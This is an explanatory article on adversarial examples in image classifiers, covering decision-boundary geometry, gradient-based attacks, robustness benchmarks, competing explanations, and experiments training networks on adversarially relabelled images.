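# Adversarial examples, learned decision boundaries, and defences that use prior knowledge

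## Decision boundaries, similarity and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer, usually by a change too slight for a person to notice. The best-known cases involve neural networks that classify photographs. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, reproduce a typical case in which a network recognises a picture of a truck but labels it an ostrich after someone adds a faint pattern of noise, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers study such inputs partly because attackers might exploit them, and partly because the errors show how differently a network and a person divide up the possible images.

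### Images as points, classifiers as divisions of space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so 3,072 numbers describe it completely. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Every picture of that size is a point in this space, and nearly all of the points are meaningless static.

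A classifier computes a score for each class from these coordinates and gives the highest-scoring class as its answer. This divides the space into regions, each with one answer. A decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes from one class to another. The boundary between "cat" and "truck", for example, lies where their scores are equal and no other class scores higher. In a neural network, the scores depend on a great many internal numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. The adjusted parameters determine where the boundary lies, and no one chooses its position directly.

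Any such division amounts to a notion of similarity. The classifier gives the same answer for all images in one region, however different they look to us, and different answers for images on opposite sides of a boundary, however alike they look. Accuracy on a test set measures only whether the classifier's division agrees with ours on the test images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that computer-vision researchers often used distance in a network's internal representation to estimate how different two images look to a person. Adversarial examples undermine that practice, since images no person can tell apart end up in different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues likened such a classifier to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but a façade elsewhere.

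Four public collections of labelled images recur in this research:

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 10 classes | 784 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 3,072 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects, 1,000 classes in the usual version | 150,528 at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels | about 1.28 million |
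| GTSRB | German road signs, 43 classes | 3,072 when shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | about 39,000 |

### The discovery in 2013

Spammers exploited this weakness long before anyone found it in image networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get an email past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. Such a filter gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Lowd and Meek showed the same thing soon afterwards. In 2013 two groups with different aims found that neural networks had the same problem.

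Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would move it into another class. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the background or to the object's structure. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. This contradicted the common assumption that a classifier keeps giving the right answer within at least a small neighbourhood of each training image. Random noise did far less damage, even in much larger amounts. On MNIST, a network correctly classified about half of a set of digits so noisy that a person could hardly make them out, but none of the adversarial digits. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from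 different training images, so the cause could not be an accident of one network.

The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set a maximum amount of change and searched within it for the change that produced the most confident wrong answer. They first attacked a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. It classified an altered 3 as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. They then turned to malicious PDF files, which their classifiers judged by counting keywords. An attacker cannot easily delete content from such a file without breaking it, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. As a partial explanation, they pointed out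 that a finite training set constrains the classifier's score only near the training examples, and that far from them the score can take almost any value.

### How an attack follows the gradient

An attacker facing 3,072 adjustable numbers needs to know which way to move each one. Calculus supplies the answer. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label, and its gradient lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses a gradient to adjust the parameters and lower the loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the general form:

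$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the parameters, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same small step $\alpha$. If a step takes the image outside the set of permitted changes $S$ around the original $x$, $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it back to the nearest permitted point. This procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A single step of the full permitted size gives the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

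Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. Take a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 weights of the same size $m$. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score changes the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 96$m$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is under 2$m$. The large effect therefore comes from many small changes all pushing the score the same way, and it grows with the number of dimensions. In their own test, a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when an attack moved each pixel value by a quarter of its range.

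Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. Researchers have not settled how much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples this near-linearity explains. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled even to fully understand why the vulnerability exists.

### Stating and testing a claim of robustness

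A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies which changes to the input are allowed. Most papers use a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of a given input. Under the most common measure, the L∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image can change at once. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes two alternatives, the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels differ.

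The usual limits on the size of a change are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, reasoning that changes this small should not alter the correct label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, still uses the ImageNet limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right whatever permitted change an attacker makes. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly. It classified 66.58% correctly under the benchmark's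 standard set of attacks and 66.56% under a slightly different set. Many other defences appeared to work until a different attack defeated them almost completely.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's answer cannot change anywhere within a stated distance of an input. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues caution that this bound is often well below the true value, especially when the classifier was not trained for certification.

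The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming this by default, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. An adaptive attack is also designed for a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack designed after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, in which the attacker may use all of those details.

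Biggio and Roli give an example of why this is necessary. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDFs around a nonlinear classifier, attacked it as aggressively as they could, and succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the nonlinearity protected the detector. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and detectors of this kind proved vulnerable when they later tried a gradient-based attack. Many defences since then have also seemed robust until someone tried a more suitable attack, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow but does not remove the adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes tailored attacks that got around thirteen published defences, most of which had been evaluated in a way their authors considered adaptive. Rando and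 colleagues still describe robustness to small changes as largely unsolved.

### Why supply prior knowledge

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 points, while the number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits. Countless boundaries fit all the labelled points but disagree elsewhere. Suppose that every stop sign in a training set is both red and octagonal, and that no other sign is either. A boundary based on colour and one based on shape would both classify the examples perfectly, but they would disagree on a stop sign under green light, and the labelled images don't determine which is right. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about robustness: ordinary training does not require it, so someone has to add that requirement.

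Some outside assumption always enters, if only through the choice of model, which Serban and colleagues describe as the designer's inductive bias. A norm ball is itself a modest piece of prior knowledge. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe it as a way of copying a label from a known point to its near neighbours, and adversarial training, which feeds a classifier worst-case altered images as it learns, puts that assumption to work. But the assumption covers only a minute part of the space. Designers who want to say more about images have drawn mainly on five kinds of knowledge:

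- Symmetries are changes, such as a shift or a rotation, that leave the correct label as it was.
- Logical rules connect a label to other properties that a separate detector can check, as when a stop sign has to be an octagon.
- Knowledge of parts specifies which components an object has and how they fit together.
- A generative model of images captures which pixel patterns real pictures tend to contain.
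- Facts about biological vision suggest designs that copy some feature of the eye or brain, in the hope that the resulting errors will be more like ours.

Mumuni and Mumuni sort the field differently, by the form in which the knowledge reaches the network (equations, graphs of related concepts, logic, probabilities, or the parameters of a large pretrained model), with brain-inspired designs as a separate branch. They argue that conventional defences cannot detect an illogical answer and that prior knowledge can provide a way to do so. This is plausible but needs testing case by case, because the knowledge often enters through a component that has itself learned from examples, such as an octagon detector, and an adaptive attacker can attack that component too.

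### Whether small changes are the right test

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, objected to much of this research on practical grounds. More than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a small norm ball, and many cited security as the reason. The group looked for a real system in which an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer creates an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no expertise and always works.

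An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on such images. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time had withstood every attack within its stated limit, a change of at most 0.3 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused an error, typically within about six tries.

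This seems right as a criticism of security claims, and Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, largely accept it. They call the norm-ball setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defend it for other purposes. One is finding rare failures. A system that fails one time in a billion will almost certainly pass a million random trials, but a deliberate search may expose the failure. Another is measuring the gap between machine and human judgement, since an attacker can often reduce the accuracy of a classifier that beats people on ordinary images to the level of guessing. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) similarly treats adversarial perturbations as evidence that a model's internal representations diverge from human perception. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that small changes are worth studying for such reasons.

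If a person's answer stays the same throughout a norm ball and the classifier's changes, the classifier has a boundary where the person does not, whether or not that matters to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues add that a classifier that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing the norm-ball test is much weaker evidence that the classifier's boundaries match a person's. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the most successful defences trained directly on the norm-ball measure and that their gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change. The 2026 work on human-aligned categorization likewise concludes that a classifier can resist small changes without grouping images as people do.

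## How close decision boundaries lie to ordinary images

An adversarial example shows that a decision boundary passes close to an image in one direction, but not where the boundary lies in other directions, which is where several of the proposed explanations differ. The same adversarial example could come from a thin spike of another class reaching towards the image or from a broad region of that class beside it. To tell such cases apart, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the boundary in 50 directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026).

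### Fifty perpendicular directions

The team took ten images from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a standard version and an adversarially trained version. They measured straight-line (L2) distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On this scale, opposite corners of the space of images are about 55 apart. A distance of 0.5 is equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps out of 255.

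For each image, a program looked for the shortest change that made the network answer wrongly. It then searched again, with the extra condition that the new change had to be perpendicular to every earlier one:

$$\min_{\delta_m}\; \frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\lVert\delta_m\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \delta_k, \delta_m\rangle = 0 \;\text{ for all } k<m$$

Here $\delta_m$ is the $m$-th change, $L$ is the loss, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on length. The program also required the classifier to give a wrong answer and the pixel values to stay legal. Two changes are perpendicular when the products of their corresponding pixel values add up to zero. The first change points to the nearest boundary, and each later change points to the nearest boundary in the directions that remain. The search may miss a shorter route, so every distance it finds is an upper bound.

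Some earlier studies built perpendicular directions and then clipped the altered pixels back into the valid range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 MNIST images, they found no pair that was still exactly perpendicular.

The table gives the number of images, out of 100, that the ResNet-50 networks still classified correctly after a move of a given length:

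| Distance moved | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the standard network, all 100 images had a boundary within 0.5 in each of the first ten directions. The distance grew more and more slowly up to direction 50, with most of the growth in the first few directions. The changes to the images became noticeable at about direction 20 for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond direction 50 for the standard network.

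The team also explored the space between these directions by following 100 random mixtures of them per image towards the boundary. The distance usually varied smoothly, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. This evidence is incomplete because the team left out the many mixtures that reached the limits of legal pixel values before they met a boundary. In the worst case, only about 40% of the mixtures remained for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

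Results on MNIST were similar but less striking. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions, and with six directions, about 90% of the random mixtures left the legal pixel range first. Digits are almost entirely black and white, so their pixels are already at the limits of that range.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, training method affected boundary distance far more than network design or accuracy did. The two standard networks had nearly the same distances. The larger of the two adversarially trained networks had somewhat greater distances than the smaller, but this difference was small compared with the gap between standard and adversarial training. The comparison covered only two designs, both convolutional networks of the same family, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of network.

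After adversarial training, the 50 directions around most images also led to a more even mix of wrong classes than in the standard network. This held for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 and for six with the larger network. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that closeness and meaning are less strongly linked in the robust network, whose boundaries are farther away but less often lead to related classes.

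### How sharply the boundary bends

A curve's curvature at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has curvature zero. A boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 perpendicular directions running along it, each with its own curvature. To compute these curvatures, Paiton and colleagues took the difference between the scores of two classes, which is zero on the boundary, and described the boundary near a point as a height above a flat surface. The second derivatives of that height measure how fast the boundary bends away from that surface. The calculation requires smooth functions, so they trained new networks without the sharp corners that standard ones have. On spheres, whose curvature is known to be one over the radius, their formula was correct to within rounding error. Two formulas from earlier papers were often wrong by orders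 of magnitude.

They then applied it around 50 images, with ten directions each. At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more where an attack had crossed it than at points between two test images, and more along the directions the search had found than along random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images. For the larger network, the team could repeat this on only ten images, but the results were consistent.

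### Isolated pockets and the linear account

The 2026 measurements are strong evidence, at least for CIFAR-10, against an early suggestion about the shape of adversarial regions. When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, they suggested that these might form tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. A random point would then almost never fall in a pocket, even though every image had one next to it. The 2026 measurements instead found boundaries that stay close to the image across dozens of directions, and mostly between those directions too, so the regions they enclose must be much larger than pockets.

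Goodfellow and colleagues had rejected pockets in 2014 on the strength of their linear account, in which many small changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the score. The weights need not be equal for this. If the $i$-th pixel value has weight $w_i$ and an attacker moves it by $\eta_i$, at most $\epsilon$ up or down, the score changes by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

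The attacker reaches this maximum by moving each value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the changes add 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, or 0.08 in all.

On this account, any direction with some component along the gradient eventually reaches the boundary, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues altered an MNIST digit along one such direction and found long unbroken stretches where the model misclassified it. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. In one test, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

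The broad regions in the 2026 data fit this well, but strict linearity does not fit the data. If a classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to the boundary, so the search would find only one direction. With ten classes and flat boundaries, it could find at most nine, one for each wrong class. Finding 50 at small distances requires boundaries that bend around the image, and the measured curvature was greatest in the directions the search had found. "Nearly linear" may therefore describe what happens along a short attack path, but it describes the boundary as a whole poorly.

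A theorem from 2026 shows how far near-linearity along a short path can go. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with random weights. Their networks sort inputs into two classes by whether a single output is positive or negative. The simplified version of the proof has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

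- The output at a given input is no larger than some constant $a$.
- The gradient there has a length of at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$.

Following the gradient downhill therefore lowers the output at a rate of at least $2C/3$. Over a distance of $2a/C$, the output falls by at least $4a/3$, which is more than the $a$ needed to change its sign. The full theorem shows that a single gradient step is enough to change the sign, with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the distance is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of its length, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

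"Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, before any training. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. An untrained network has no correct classifications for a perturbation to change, and training can move its boundaries closer to the inputs or farther away. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the data cause the whole problem, because boundaries lie close to the input before the network is trained on any data.

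### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the linear account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. More pixels let an attacker change the score more, but the score itself grows in the same proportion. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, an attacker needed a straight-line distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. In both cases this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the digits looked equally altered.

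They also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. An attack on a black image turns its right half grey and then white, at which point the image actually belongs to the other class.

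Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose the images form a thin horizontal sheet, with cats on the left and trucks on the right. A vertical decision boundary between them classifies every image correctly and is far from most of them. If the boundary tilts until it is almost horizontal, it still crosses the sheet along the same line, so it classifies nearly all the images the same way. But it now lies just above the cats and just below the trucks, so a small vertical move takes an image across it.

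Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the boundary for normally distributed data whose variance is 1 along the sheet and one millionth across it. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, so test accuracy would barely change. By their formula for a perfectly flat sheet, the same tilt reduces each image's distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong tilts appeared when they set regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights) too low, so they regard the worst cases as a form of overfitting.

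Their analysis covers only linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is still largely conjecture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. If so, the boundary should lie farther from the images after adversarial training, as Paiton and colleagues found, but other explanations imply the same result. They did not measure the angle between the boundary and the data, and they list the link with overfitting as future work. The 2026 measurements neither strengthen nor weaken the tilt account.

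### Directions that lead away from real images

The thin sheet in Tanay and Griffin's picture is commonly called the data manifold, a surface of relatively few dimensions on or near which all natural images lie. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, drew attention to the number of directions that lead off it, called the codimension. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the whole space has $d$, the codimension is $d-k$. A network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it, because it has no training examples there.

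One experiment tested the effect of spare dimensions using two circles, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. It kept the circles fixed and added more and more empty dimensions around them. Standard networks became steadily easier to fool, although the task had not changed. This is fairly good evidence that spare dimensions make networks more vulnerable, at least for a toy problem.

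The angle measurements are less convincing. With one spare direction, 88% of the adversarial changes pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, and with 500 spare directions 93% did. But in the second case, which has 501 dimensions, well over 99% of random directions would be that close to perpendicular. The direction straight towards the other circle is also perpendicular, so a change can point both "off the manifold" and directly towards the other class.

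High codimension, meaning that the input space has many more dimensions than the data occupies, seems to allow a classifier to make errors on adversarial examples without making those errors inevitable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, made essentially no errors on the altered points, however many dimensions they added. Those attacks targeted neural networks, so the comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method. An attack they designed against that method for MNIST succeeded, but the altered digits began to look like the digits the classifier mistook them for.

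Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation for why networks go wrong so close to ordinary images. They describe training in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the decision boundary moves until it lies almost flat against the image manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow bulges that put each training example on its proper side, passing slightly below images of cats, for example, and slightly above images of guacamole. Shallow dimples require less bending of the boundary, and they are enough to separate the classes if the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. They observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions.

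In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial changes are tiny because the decision boundary is only a dimple's depth away from the image. They look like noise because they run perpendicular to the direction towards real images of the target class, and a random perpendicular direction spreads the change thinly over all the pixels. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which takes effort and lowers accuracy somewhat. The best attack then runs partly along the manifold, so the altered image starts to resemble the other class.

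Paiton and colleagues (2026) did not estimate where the manifold of natural images lies, so they cannot say whether their 50 directions lead off it. The distances they measured fit the dimpled model, with shallow dimples in the standard network and deeper ones after adversarial training. The curvatures fit it less well. Shamir and colleagues expect deeper dimples to need sharper turns, but the adversarially trained boundaries were flatter everywhere Paiton and colleagues measured them. This is a reason to doubt the model but does not refute it, because the sharp turns could lie elsewhere, on the slopes between dimples.

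### Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The explanations so far concern networks or how they learn. A more pessimistic argument is that no classifier could do better, because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If a region fills at least half of the cube of all possible images, the share of the cube that lies farther than $\epsilon$ from that region is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$, however many dimensions there are. For CIFAR-10, whose cube measures 55 from corner to corner, at most about 3.5 parts in a million of the cube lie farther than 2 from the region. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to "cat", everything else fills more than half, so almost every point in the cat region is close to a point outside it.

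Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review the theorem that Shafahi and colleagues built on this in 2018. It gives a lower limit on the probability $P$ that a random image of a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$:

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

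$U$ is the highest density that the class reaches in the cube. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and more than 99% of its images would be vulnerable at a distance of 1. The theorem holds for any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to the class, even one that makes no errors on unaltered images. Also in 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had networks tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Gilmer's group found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, so leaving the manifold cannot explain those examples.

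One reply is that people do better, even though their judgements also divide up the cube and a theorem about every classifier should cover them too. Goodfellow and colleagues report that people have no difficulty reading MNIST digits after an attack has moved every pixel by a quarter of its range. This is weak evidence, since that attack targeted a network, and an attack that followed a person's own "gradient" might succeed. Adversarially trained networks are stronger evidence. Attacks within a distance of 0.5 made the standard ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues misclassify all 100 images, and the adversarially trained one 28. The design, the images and the number of dimensions were the same, so dimension alone cannot explain the position of the standard network's boundaries.

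The theorem guarantees less as $U$ grows, and $U$ is larger for classes that are packed more tightly. Real photographs of cats are far from evenly spread over the cube. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real classes are packed like this by fitting a box around all the images of each class and computing its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the typical volume was about $10^{-1000}$. With $U$ that large, the theorem's lower bound on the probability falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing about these images.

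The boxes are certainly too small, because the team used a few hundred images per class plus flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies, which cannot cover everything a class contains. But the average shrinkage per dimension would have to be over a thousand times weaker before the theorem applied to changes of the size that attacks use. Tight packing does not prove that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also lie far enough apart, which the team considers practically impossible to check for real images.

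They therefore tested this directly by scaling three image collections down to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side: photographs of 30 kinds of food, AI-generated pictures sorted by which of ten generators had made them, and the seeds. They trained 192 networks on these images, using four designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences. For the most robust network at each size, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled it on 90% of the images. Between the smallest and largest sizes, this fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures. Making the network choose a particular wrong class required only a modestly larger change, and the difference also shrank as the images grew.

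The strength of this evidence depends on how distance is measured. The change needed in each pixel became smaller, but a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so the same results imply that the total straight-line distance to the boundary rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the AI-generated pictures. Trained networks thus fall between two simpler cases. For Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, the change per pixel stayed constant as the images of digits grew. For Daniely and Mehalel's random networks, the total distance stays roughly constant, which would have meant a 39-fold drop in the squared change per pixel between the two image sizes here.

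Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They note that it was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where a network has to rely on faint traces left by the generator. This suggests that the patterns a network uses to tell classes apart may be so slight that a very small change can reverse them, a cause that none of these geometric accounts includes.

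## Training a classifier on adversarial images with wrong-looking labels

If ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict their labels, a network should be able to learn its task from those patterns alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training a classifier on images whose labels look wrong to a person.

The researchers first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the network put it in that class, and relabelled it as that class. Each change had an L2 norm (straight-line length) of at most 0.5. For example, they might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch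 on only the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each image got a random target. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every deer got the target "dog" and every dog got "frog". They also ran both versions on a form of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary test images, reduced ImageNet |
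|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, the new network never saw a single correctly labelled image.

### Why fixed targets are the better test

With random targets, the visible content of the original image doesn't predict its label, because the images labelled "cat" show all ten classes. But an attack towards "cat" may add a faint visible feature, such as a trace of a cat's colouring, and a network can learn from that trace because nothing else visible predicts the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the random-target images, using ten features that provably withstand small changes. The classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly.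 Some of the 63.3% therefore comes from ordinary visible features, probably more than Goh's simple classifier could pick up.

Fixed targets prevent this. Every image labelled "dog" shows a deer, so a network that learned to call anything that looks like a deer "dog" would fit the training data perfectly but get nearly all the test images wrong. Correct test answers have to come from the added patterns, even though the visible animal predicts the training label just as reliably. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on this version, worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

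Other researchers have reproduced the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators each rebuilt the experiment and got it to work. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

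It is less clear that networks prefer the faint patterns to the visible ones. The original team reported this preference in its replies to commentators (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*). But Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target experiment with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value and found otherwise. The new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images and followed the misleading visible rule for 40.4%.

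### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

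It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the correct label on average, but an attacker can push that average below zero. If the average agreement is 0.3 and a permitted change can lower it by 0.5, the feature predicts the label on real images but points to the wrong class on altered ones. Ordinary training uses only the agreement on real images. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive signal.

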